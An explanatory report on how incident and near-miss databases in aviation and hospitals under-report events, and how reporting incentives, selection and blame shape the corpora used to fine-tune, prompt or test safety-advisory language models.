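# Training safety-advisory AI on incident and near-miss reports

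## What are incident databases, and how is advisory AI built from them?

An incident database is a collection of reports about events that went wrong or nearly did. Aviation authorities, hospitals, railways and shipping companies keep them so that one crew or ward can learn from what happened to another. Researchers and public agencies now connect these databases to large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and reply in text. The models sort new reports, explain causes and suggest precautions. A model that does any of this for people who make safety decisions is a safety-advisory AI, and the reports used to train, prompt or test it are its incident corpus.

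Such a model has access only to reports of events. A report reaches a database after several people have decided to write it, keep it and categorize it.

### Incidents, near misses and reports

An incident is an event that harmed, or could have harmed, people or property. A near miss is an incident that caused no harm because of luck or a timely recovery. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives an example in *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*: a nurse hands a patient the pills meant for their roommate, and the patient notices the mistake.

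Incident databases define near misses differently. AHRQ's explainer defines a near miss as an event that did not injure the patient, but only because of chance. The agency's standard reporting forms, which the patient-safety organisation ECRI describes in *Prevalence of Adverse Events*, classify an event that reaches the patient as an incident, with or without harm, and an event that does not reach the patient as a near miss. If a patient swallows the wrong pill and happens to suffer no harm, the event is therefore a near miss under the explainer's definition but an incident on the forms. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) uses a third definition, which covers harm avoided by chance, prevention or mitigation. In a corpus that combines several hospital databases, the same label can mean different things.

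Reporting can be voluntary, or mandatory if a law or regulator requires someone to report certain events. Many systems combine the two. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* explains that England's national system for patient safety is largely voluntary, except where a record of a death or severe harm also fulfils a legal duty to notify.

Most reports have a narrative and coding. The narrative is a free-text account of what happened, and the coding is the set of fixed categories that someone has assigned to the report, such as event type, cause or severity.

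### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-documented voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport on December 1, 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the anniversary issue of the ASRS newsletter, CALLBACK.

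The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to write more freely to an agency that could not punish them. Operations began on April 15, 1976. Anyone may file a report. The programme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 11,992 in June 2026. Of those, airline and air taxi pilots sent 5,792, flight attendants 2,022, private and other general aviation pilots 1,896, controllers 432 and mechanics 289.

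FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, promises two things to the reporter. One is confidentiality: the FAA will not ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA will not tell. The other is limited immunity. If the FAA learns from some other source that a pilot broke a rule, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that:

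- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot lacked qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known of it.

NASA stamps the date on a strip from the top of the form and sends it back as proof of filing. People therefore file partly to protect themselves, which affects what they write. Controllers come under a separate programme with its own terms. Filing with NASA does not replace any report that another rule requires.

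NASA does not check whether reports are true, and it states in a notice on *ASRS Database Online* that it cannot confirm the details. Even honest, experienced witnesses can be wrong. In its notes for users of the data, the FAA gives the example of senior pilots, whose estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in clear air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's measurements.

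### From event to published report

A small event near Monterey, California, shows how many steps lie between an occurrence and a public record. CALLBACK's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes the pilot's account. The pilot was flying alone up the coast and radioed air traffic control at least four times for permission to cross the controlled airspace around Monterey, but got no answer. The pilot descended to 1,300 feet to pass beneath the outer ring of that airspace, then turned east to stay close to the shore and entered the core, where controlled airspace reaches down to the ground. The pilot turned back, and the incursion lasted about a minute and covered half a mile.

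No controller called, and the account mentions no other aircraft nearby. If the pilot had not noticed the mistake, the pilot would have had nothing to report, even though the aircraft was broadcasting its position the whole time.

The pilot then had to decide that a harmless minute was worth reporting and write it up, which NASA (2025) estimates takes 30 minutes. Immunity may have been one motive, since the incursion was a rule violation. The pilot also ends the narrative by complaining about poor radio reception south of Carmel and proposing a new transceiver on a ridge, which suggests that getting the reception fixed was another. Airlines and other organisations may also forward copies of reports from their internal reporting programmes to NASA.

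Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They combine reports about the same event into one record. At this stage, NASA removes reports of accidents and crimes and sends them to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached, so ASRS contains few of the events that ended worst. NASA keeps a few basic facts from every other report, but only some receive a full analysis. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) lists the types that always do: near midair collisions, controlled flight towards terrain, loss of control, critical equipment problems and critical conflicts on the ground. An airspace incursion like the one at Monterey is not on the list, so an analyst judges whether to select it.

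The analysts may telephone the reporter to clear up a point, and they remove identifying details. In another narrative from the same issue of CALLBACK, the airports appear as "ZZZ" and "ZZZ1" and a radio frequency as "XXX.XY", though Monterey and Carmel are still named. Once the record is final, NASA destroys the original report. This protects the reporter, but it also means nobody can later compare the record with what the reporter sent.

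Analysts code reports using NASA's 16-page *ASRS Coding Form* (2024). For the Monterey report, an analyst would probably tick "airspace violation" as the anomaly, flight crew as the detector, "exited penetrated airspace" as the result and "situational awareness" among the human factors. The primary problem is harder to code because the pilot blamed a loss of awareness, the decision to fly under the airspace instead of over it, and the silence on the radio. The analyst could defend choosing either "human factors" or the category for air traffic control equipment, and the form also offers "ambiguous". Whichever the analyst picks becomes the cause used in later searches and statistics.

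The last step is publication, usually in the searchable public database. FAA's *Business Rules*, an undated page, puts the share of submitted reports that enter the database at less than 20%. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, gave an older, more exact estimate of about 13% of the 219,092 reports received from 2008 to 2011. Annual intake has roughly doubled since then, to 106,087 reports in 2023, so the share could well be lower today unless NASA's capacity for full analysis has grown as fast. Even at the 20% ceiling, fewer than 2,400 of the reports from June 2026 would enter the database.

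The chance that an event of a given kind ends up as a report in the database is its reporting probability. It is a product of the steps above:

P(in database) = P(noticed) × P(filed, if noticed) × P(selected, if filed)

Selection alone can greatly change the mix of events in the database. NASA fully analyses all reports of near midair collisions. Suppose a less serious kind of event happens just as often and crews report it just as often, but NASA selects only 13% of those reports. The database will then hold between seven and eight reports of near collisions for every report of the other kind, before analysts merge duplicates. The first two factors are much harder to measure because they concern events of which NASA has no record. For such reasons, the FAA generally advises against using ASRS data to determine distributions or trends, and recommends using it to find hazards and accident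 precursors that deserve further analysis.

### Hospital reports and the AI Incident Database

Hospital systems also rely on a nurse, pharmacist or doctor describing an event they were involved in, usually on a form within the hospital. AHRQ's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* classes this as passive surveillance, in contrast to active methods such as direct observation or chart review. The volumes can be far larger than in aviation. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* counts 829,300 recorded events in three months, 97% of them incidents and the rest risks, outcomes and examples of good care. The total doesn't measure how many events occurred, only how many staff recorded. Few such collections are open to outside researchers. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* (Wong, Gong and Ushiro, 2025) names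 US databases on drugs, vaccines and medical devices and two Japanese projects as the open sources. Work on language models in medicine relies on them.

The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, covers harms and near harms from AI systems. Its material comes mostly from the press. Anyone can submit a published account, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. An incident therefore usually enters the database only if a journalist found it worth covering, whereas an ASRS report starts with someone in the cockpit or control tower noticing a problem.

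### Three ways a language model uses reports

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, when the prediction is wrong. Developers can fine-tune a general model by continuing this training on incident reports. The model can then answer without looking anything up, because what it learned is stored in its parameters. For the same reason, it cannot reliably trace a piece of advice back to the reports that shaped it.

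One use of this method is to generate hazard scenarios. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, built a tool that does this. An analyst names an outcome, such as a damaged airliner on final approach in clear weather, and the model returns a list of contributing factors and a narrative in the style of an ASRS report. The analyst then judges whether the scenario deserves attention. The researchers tried fine-tuning the model on ASRS records, as well as prompting it with and without worked examples. A separate search links each scenario to the most similar real reports.

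Training of this kind assumes that a report's coded fields match its narrative. In the sample record that Mascia and colleagues print, they do not. The coded fields describe a cargo flight climbing with a failed flight control computer, but the narrative describes an aircraft preparing to land with a warning about its wing slats, a briefing for the flight attendants and an announcement to passengers. It is unclear whether the mix-up happened in the database or in the paper, but a model fine-tuned on such a pair would learn the wrong connection.

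**Retrieval.** Here the reports stay outside the model, in a searchable store. Software converts each narrative into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and compares the two, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d that of a report, and a value near 1 means the two are close in meaning. The software copies the closest reports into the prompt, and the model writes its answer using them. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. NASA researchers have built such a tool for ASRS. *Kaona*, by Paradis, Matthews and colleagues, illustrates it with the query "drowsy pilot". A keyword search finds only reports containing those words, while a search by meaning also finds reports of a sleeping pilot. The user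 can then discuss the selected narratives with a chatbot, for instance to help write a newsletter.

Retrieval suits questions about a specific place or job. *AISA* (2026), a system for highway construction, takes a description of a planned task and finds narratives of similar past accidents, which planners can use in a job safety analysis before work starts. *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models* (2026) recommends changes to road intersections. It looks up similar locations and their crash histories, and gives the model a predefined set of countermeasures so that it doesn't invent its own. Users of a retrieval system can open and check the cited cases. But if nobody reported an event, the system will have no case to support a precaution against it, however common the event is.

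**Coding.** In the third use, the model does the analyst's job of reading a new narrative and filling in the categories. This is attractive because expert coding is slow and narratives contain details that fixed fields miss. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on extracting eight kinds of information from US investigators' accident narratives, including events, hazards, human factors and consequences. The model also had to mark which items contributed to or resulted in others, and quote the passage it relied on. Shipping has similar projects. For example, the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics applied language models to near misses shared by maritime companies, as described in its *SafeMTS Report* (2025).

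A coding model's advice usually takes the form of tables, trend lines and maps of causes rather than explicit recommendations. A safety manager uses this output to decide where to spend money and training time. If the model classifies too many cases like Monterey as human factors, the manager will see a problem with pilots and may never learn about the radio.

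## How much of what happens gets reported?

Unreported events are missing from an incident database, but other records sometimes capture them. Radar stores an aircraft's track whether or not the pilot files a report, and a patient's chart often contains signs of harm that nobody entered in the hospital's incident system. A count from such a source is an independent count, because it does not depend on anyone choosing to report. Dividing the number of reported events by the independent count gives an estimate of the reporting probability. This requires both numbers to cover the same kind of event, in the same place, over the same period, and they rarely match that well.

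### Close calls at Reagan National Airport

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The jet had just turned towards runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted route along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to that runway. Even a helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot ceiling along the eastern shoreline would have passed only about 75 feet below a plane on a normal approach.

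The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, then examined data on earlier close calls there. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chairwoman, presented the results to Congress in early 2026 in her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Analysts found 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport from February 2020 through October 2024, or about 18 a year. Pilots had filed these reports under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a voluntary scheme that airlines run with the FAA. Pilots and controllers had also reported close calls through ASRS and other systems. Some of those reports may describe the same events, so the NTSB concluded only that people had reported more than one close call a month.

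Automatic systems recorded far more. The table compares their monthly averages with the 85 pilot reports, which work out at 1.5 a month.

| What the system counted | Where | Period | Average per month | Pilot reports as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Around the airport | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 | 0.4% |
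| Plane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | Helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 | 2% |
| Cockpit alerts telling pilots how to avoid a collision | Within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 | 10% |
| Plane and helicopter within 500 feet | Helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 | 27% |

None of the percentages in the last column is the reporting rate, because the pilots and the FAA's software used different criteria. The pilots had no set distance and filed a report if an encounter seemed too close to them. The software counted every pass within a nautical mile (about 6,000 feet) and less than 400 feet apart in height. Many such passes were ordinary at this airport, where controllers routinely let pilots keep clear of other traffic by eye, so the crews may have seen nothing to report.

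The data also cover different areas and periods. The 500-foot and 1,000-foot counts cover only two helicopter routes, while the alerts cover a circle around the airport. The pilot reports begin in February 2020, just before the pandemic cut air traffic, and the alert data begin three years later. The NTSB counted 4,067 passes within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet over 86 months, but the monthly averages fit those totals only if the data cover 62 months.

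The alert count also misses encounters near the ground, where collision-avoidance equipment stops issuing instructions to climb or descend. The jet was too low to receive one when the helicopter approached, so encounters like the fatal one are not among the 15 a month.

The 85 pilot reports are unrelated to the 85 encounters in the NTSB's early work on the crash. The FAA's software detected 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, and investigators singled out the 85 most serious. The average of 390 a month comes from the full total.

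The comparison does support a rough upper limit. Even if each of the 85 reports described a different pass within 500 feet on the two routes, pilots would have reported only about a quarter of such passes through this programme. A more exact figure would require matching each report to a radar track.

Although there were few reports, they described much of what investigators later found: helicopters above the recommended altitude, poor radio communication, and one controller handling both helicopters and planes. A group of controllers had proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4 after a near collision in the same place in 2013. The reports were enough to identify the hazard but not to show how often it occurred.

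Every encounter also involved two crews, and they did not report equally. Airline pilots filed the 85 reports, but the safety manager of the Army helicopter brigade told investigators that nobody had filed a report about a near midair collision, and that the brigade's pilots had submitted no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Controllers at the airport filed 520 reports on safety concerns of all kinds between January 2011 and August 2023, about 40 a year.

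Part of the difference may come from what each crew noticed. If a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment sets off an alert in an airliner, the airline crew hears it, but the helicopter crew may never know. Helicopter operators around Washington were largely unaware of the alerts they had caused, and one of them changed its procedures when it found out. The Army pilots whom investigators interviewed gave no reasons for not reporting. Some FAA staff said they feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

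Automatic detection doesn't depend on someone filing a report, but people may still have to judge the events it detects. The FAA's software also flags potentially risky events for human review. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 around Reagan National. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. According to Homendy, the reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, and less at how likely a collision had been. They did not normally look up voluntary reports. An FAA safety manager said reviewers could judge the possibility of a collision differently.

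Most of the 874 may well have been harmless. Earlier research on a different system, the conflict alerts that sound in control towers, estimated that 81% to 87% were nuisance alerts. But an analyst who searched the FAA's classifications for near collisions at this airport would have found none, which is hard to reconcile with the reports from the cockpit and the tower. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review its available data among the causes of the crash, and recommends an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters.

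### Harm to hospital patients

In hospitals, the independent count of incidents usually comes from patients' charts. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice compared Medicare patients' charts with hospitals' incident reporting systems. Medicare is the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the charts for warning signs, such as a diagnosis that was absent at admission or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 cases they flagged and identified 302 harm events. Of these, 128 were serious (for example, they prolonged the stay or caused permanent harm), and 174 needed treatment but did no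 lasting damage.

About two years after the events, the inspectors described each one to the hospital where it happened and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. The 189 hospitals that answered had captured 40 of 293 events, or 14% (95% confidence interval 10% to 18%). The true share may be somewhat higher, because a hospital could have lost the record or withheld it for fear of liability.

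Staff were no more likely to report serious harm than less serious harm. They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding in patients who had received blood thinners.

The inspectors asked hospital administrators, not staff, why the reports were missing. For 62% of the 293 events, the administrators thought that staff had not seen the event as reportable. Their explanations included that nobody had made a visible error (12%), the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%), it was slight or staff had put it right (11%), or it happened often (8%). Another 25% were events of a type that staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would do it.

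These answers suggest that reminding staff to file reports would close only part of the gap. If staff had reported every event of a kind they commonly treated as reportable, the systems would have captured 38% of the harm.

Some of the rest reflects disagreement about what counts as an incident. The inspectors counted all harm from medical care, including harm nobody could have prevented. A nurse who gives the right drug at the right dose and sees a known side effect may reasonably consider it part of the illness and its treatment. That explanation works less well for the deaths from bleeding, which most people would expect a hospital to examine.

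The inspectors repeated the comparison in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025). A chart review by HHS OIG (2022) had identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of those events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had captured 94 of them (35%) and missed 49%. The inspectors could not tell whether the other 16% had been captured.

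The reasons resembled the earlier ones. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists them as shares of the missed events:

- staff did not consider the event to be harm (46%);
- they could not separate it from the patient's underlying disease (20%);
- capturing it was not standard practice at the hospital (16%);
- the hospital's systems should have captured it but did not (8%);
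- it came to light after discharge (4%).

Two studies, ten years apart, found that hospitals missed 86% and then 49% of harm. The studies measured different things, so the drop doesn't show that hospitals got better at catching harm, though TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare both call it an improvement.

In 2012, an event counted as captured if it was in an incident reporting system, including specialised ones such as infection logs. In 2025, it also counted if any other surveillance system had detected it. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the 94 captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Both methods can find harm without a staff member deciding to report it. Hospitals may be noticing more harm than before, but the 2025 figure is not evidence that staff report more of it.

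The 2012 study had no "unclear" group, so 86% missed means 14% captured. The 2025 study did, so its captured share could be anywhere from 35% to 51%, depending on what happened to the unclear cases. The inspectors found the harm by reading charts, so a hospital that also reads charts will tend to find the same events, and both will overlook harm that nobody wrote down.

The 14% from 2012 is the better guide for an incident corpus made up of staff reports, although it describes care in 2008. Hospitals report an even smaller share of events to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 events captured in the 2025 study, but according to Fierce Healthcare they reported only 5. They reported another 7 voluntarily, which brings the total to 12 of the 266 events, or about 5%.

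HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* estimates that hospitals reported even less to state systems in 2008, only 1% of harm events. Most events did not have to be reported, since only 12% met a state's requirements. Training data drawn from such a database would include about one harm event in a hundred.

### Medication errors

A figure of 1% also circulates for medication errors, but it comes from a different source. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) states that incident reporting systems capture around 1% of medication errors in hospitals. It cites *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015), a study of two Australian hospitals.

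Westbrook's team audited 3,291 patient records and found 12,567 prescribing errors. Staff had filed incident reports on 0.12% of them. Of the 539 errors that were likely to harm the patient, staff had reported seven, or 1.3%.

The same data allow a rare look at two factors in the reporting probability. Staff noticed about 22% of the 539 potentially harmful errors. If the seven reports all came from that group, staff reported about 6% of the errors they had noticed:

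P(noticed) × P(filed, if noticed) ≈ 0.22 × 0.06 ≈ 0.013

Staff don't notice most errors, and they don't report most of the ones they do notice. Persuading them to report every error they notice would raise the share reported from 1% to 22%.

The researchers also watched nurses give patients their drugs. According to Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, 27.4% of the administrations involved an error, such as giving the wrong amount of a drug, and 10.2% involved one that could have harmed the patient. Staff reported none of these errors, so even 1% is too high an estimate of the share of drug administration errors reported at these hospitals.

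Figures from the Swedish region that Krifors and colleagues studied also suggest that most medication errors go unreported. Its hospitals and clinics give about 2.7 million doses a year and record about 13,000 incidents, of which 5% to 6%, or 650 to 780, are medication errors. The paper cites observational studies in which 11.7% to 13.2% of doses involved an error. If the Swedish rate were similar, the region would have more than 300,000 errors a year and reports on roughly 0.2% of them. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from other hospitals and the reports include mistakes made before anyone gave the drug.

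Many of the missing errors are trivial, and a hospital would gain little from hundreds of thousands of reports about late tablets. The bigger problem is that the number of reports may not track the number of errors. Westbrook and colleagues found no relationship between how many medication incidents staff reported and how many errors the audit and observation revealed. They studied only two hospitals, so this is weak evidence of a general rule, but it is still a reason not to assume that a hospital with more reports is more dangerous.

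### Differences between events, staff and hospitals

If every kind of event had the same 14% chance of being reported, a database of reports would be a small but representative sample of events. The 2012 hospital study seems to offer some support for this. Staff reported 13% of harm related to medication, 16% related to general patient care, 11% related to surgery and other procedures, and 16% related to infection.

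The similarity disappears when events are divided into narrower types. Staff reported all 5 falls with injury and none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. They reported 7 of 29 cases of delirium or other changes in mental state, 2 of 17 cases of low blood sugar, 5 of 19 less severe pressure ulcers and none of the 3 more severe ones.

The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the widest gap, which is between falls and fluid overload. Treating the events as a simple random sample gives a 95% interval for the share that staff reported of 48% to 100% for falls and 0% to 14% for fluid overload. A model trained on the staff reports would have five examples of falls and none of fluid overload, even though fluid overload was almost five times as common.

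Hospital administrators gave HHS OIG a plausible reason why falls are reported more often than blood clots. Everybody recognises a fall when it happens, while a clot develops over days and has no obvious beginning. The administrators worried that hospitals would spend their prevention budgets on falls as a result. Many hospitals also train staff specifically to report falls. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, however, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of serious falls.

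Nurses wrote 31 of the 40 hospital reports in the 2012 study and filed most of the reports in the Australian states covered by *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. Nurses spend more time at the bedside, and nobody counted what each profession had noticed, so it's unclear whether doctors report a smaller share of what they see. Either way, the narratives mostly describe care from a nurse's point of view. Harm that a surgeon would be the first to recognise may be harder to find in them, and the 2025 study found that hospitals were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures.

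Reporting also varies between hospitals. In the 2025 study, teaching hospitals missed harm events more often than other hospitals did, according to Fierce Healthcare. The inspectors suggested that the more complex care at teaching hospitals could make harm harder to recognise. They also found that definitions of harm varied so widely that staff at one hospital might have to report an event that staff at another could ignore.

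The same problem can look different in incident reports from different regions. In 2005–06, medication incidents made up 24.4% of all incident reports in Western Australia but 14.1% in New South Wales. The gap could reflect differences in care, reporting habits or coding, and it is impossible to tell which from the reports alone.

There is much less evidence on patients' race or language. The 2012 study gave capture rates by type of event but not by patient group. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* analysed more than 11,000 reported errors from Australian hospitals, but the reports recorded only the patients' age and gender, so the researchers could not examine whether a patient's preferred language was English. Even with that information, they would have needed an independent count for each language group, because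 a low number of reports about one group could mean safer care or more unreported harm.

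## What do blame and self-protection do to reports?

Incident reports often describe the reporter's own mistake or a colleague's. Fear of blame keeps some people from reporting, and a promise of immunity leads to reports that would otherwise not be filed, so both affect which events enter the database. Self-protection can also change how an event is described, because a writer who expects a dispute over responsibility may word the report defensively.

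### Events that staff withhold

Pilots had reported only a small share of the close passes at Reagan National. When the NTSB investigated the collision, it also found that staff in the Air Traffic Organization, the part of the FAA that employs controllers, feared retaliation. Homendy said some staff spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. One air traffic safety specialist waited until her retirement was final before describing several occasions when nobody filed a required report, and harassment for objecting to unsafe practices. At the NTSB's hearing, organisers separated managers from their subordinates because they worried that sitting close together was influencing the answers.

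Homendy gave no figure for how many people were afraid or how many events they withheld. Controllers at the airport told investigators that they felt comfortable using the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), the FAA's voluntary programme for controllers, and the 520 reports they filed support that statement. One possible explanation is that ATSAP promises confidentiality and no punishment, while a mandatory report puts an error on the official record. If so, fear would reduce mandatory reporting more than voluntary reporting.

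The disagreement about the FAA's culture predates both the crash and ATSAP. In Paylor (2007), a safety official from the controllers' union accuses the Air Traffic Organization of having "a blame and punishment culture", while the organization's acting head describes its safety culture as very strong.

Investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in the Army brigade, and pilots said they were comfortable raising concerns with safety officers and commanders. Yet the pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Company safety officers did most of the safety paperwork, and none of the pilots interviewed described entering an event themselves. They may have mentioned close calls that nobody wrote down.

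Homendy cited research in which other pilots said they don't report because of the effort, fear of the consequences and doubt that a report will change anything. Washington's controllers had reason to doubt that reports would change anything. Members of the group that proposed moving Route 4 recalled that senior managers gave them no explanation for why the FAA had not adopted the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for movement on the ground. The NTSB has recommended that the Army survey its helicopter pilots about what keeps them from reporting, and that an independent panel review the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture.

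Fear of blame also recurs in research on the English health service. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of that research, describes focus groups in mental health care in which many participants thought that incident reports existed mainly to apportion blame. Ambulance staff recalled fearing punishment but said that things had improved.

An incident corpus does not show why a report is missing, whether because a controller was afraid to file it, a pilot was too busy or a nurse had given up on reporting.

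### Reports filed for protection

Pilots file ASRS reports "sometimes to gain immunity from an FAA enforcement action", as AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* puts it. AOPA is the main association of US private pilots. Immunity doesn't encourage all reports equally, because it is worth something only to a pilot who has broken a rule and whom the FAA might catch by other means. In simplified form, a pilot has a reason to file when

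B + pS > C

Here B is the value the pilot places on warning others, p is the chance that the FAA learns of the violation from another source, S is the penalty that filing would prevent, and C is the trouble of writing the report. If a pilot notices a confusing chart but breaks no rule, S is zero. If a pilot breaks a rule when nobody else could have noticed, p is close to zero. Immunity therefore mostly adds reports of violations that radar, a controller or another crew probably caught.

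The same inequality implies that better surveillance can increase the number of reports without any change in how people fly. If the FAA installs equipment that detects more altitude errors, p rises and more pilots have a reason to file. A model that treats the trend in reports as a trend in events would warn that altitude errors are increasing.

Much of the evidence on immunity comes from a 1979 political fight described in a law journal article, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). Under the more generous ASRS rules of the time, one report protected everyone involved in an event, including people who had not filed. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, wanted to abolish this immunity. He complained that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

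Bond also said that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. That would be 26% of the 440 total. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed. If Burton was describing the same 116 cases, that leaves about 84 blocked by reports, or roughly one in five of the 440.

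Supporters of immunity answered that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters. This figure came from a check of some 3,300 FAA queries, of which 175 matched a report, at a time when ASRS received about 5,500 reports a year. But it covers only the cases where pilots turned out to need protection. The rules gave pilots only a few days to file, often before they could know whether the FAA had noticed anything. Those who filed just in case, as that airline had told them to, would mostly fall in the other 97%. The share of reports that people filed for protection could therefore be far higher than 3%, but these figures are not enough to estimate it.

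The 1979 compromise kept immunity but limited it to the person who filed the report. Eisenbraun predicted that several people would report the same event, each for their own protection, so the total number of reports could hold steady while the mix changed. He also expected fewer reports from people with a previous violation, who no longer qualified for immunity. His article appeared too soon after the change to test either prediction.

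The conditions for immunity still favour honest mistakes by pilots with clean records, so ASRS probably over-represents such mistakes. But these reports can be valuable, like the Monterey pilot's complaint about radio reception.

The requirement that a violation be inadvertent may also affect how pilots word their reports. A pilot who took a shortcut has a motive to describe it as a misunderstanding. This should not help, because NASA keeps the report confidential, but pilots do not always understand the rules. Bond's plan would have kept reports anonymous, yet in 1979 the president of the airline pilots' union warned that nobody would give a detailed account and then let the FAA build a case on it.

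### Accounts that shift responsibility

*Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports* (Cooper, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured how often reporters blame someone. The researchers randomly sampled 2,679 reports on care outside hospitals, dated April 2005 to September 2013, from the national database for England and Wales. They removed reports that described no patient safety incident or concerned other kinds of care, which left 2,148, about two-thirds of them from family practices.

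The researchers counted a report as blaming someone if its free text attributed fault to a person or group. A report that described only a system failure, such as a computer misreading a prescription and printing half a tablet instead of one and a half, counted as no blame. One researcher coded the reports, and a second independently coded 268 of them. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

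| Who the report blames | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,173 | 55% |
| Someone else, in the reporter's own judgement | 766 | 36% |
| Someone else, in another person's judgement | 128 | 6% |
| The reporter, in the reporter's own judgement | 28 | 1% |
| The reporter, in another person's judgement | 13 | 1% |
| Someone, but the source of the blame is unclear | 40 | 2% |

Reporters were 27 times as likely to blame someone else as to blame themselves. One wrote that a hospital doctor had taken down a dying patient's pain medication pump, and described the doctor's "complete lack of knowledge". The report didn't mention how busy the department was or what training the doctor had received. Many of the reports that blamed someone were written in response to a complaint or because the reporter expected one.

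Some of this blame was surely fair. Cooper and colleagues had only the reports, so they could not tell whether the doctor with the pump was careless, overworked or both. Reporters often discover a mistake that someone else made earlier, and they cannot describe it accurately without describing that person's fault. That may be why blame of others was so common in reports about discharge planning (82%) and referrals (62%), where one team takes over from another. It was much rarer in reports about pressure ulcers (18%). A model that learned causes from these narratives would associate careless colleagues with discharge problems far more than with pressure ulcers, even if poor staffing were equally responsible for both.

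People often blamed individuals even when they recognised a wider cause. They did so in 56% of the 216 reports whose main contributing factor was organisational, such as staffing levels. Removing names does not solve this. The database received the reports without identifying details, but the judgements were still in the text.

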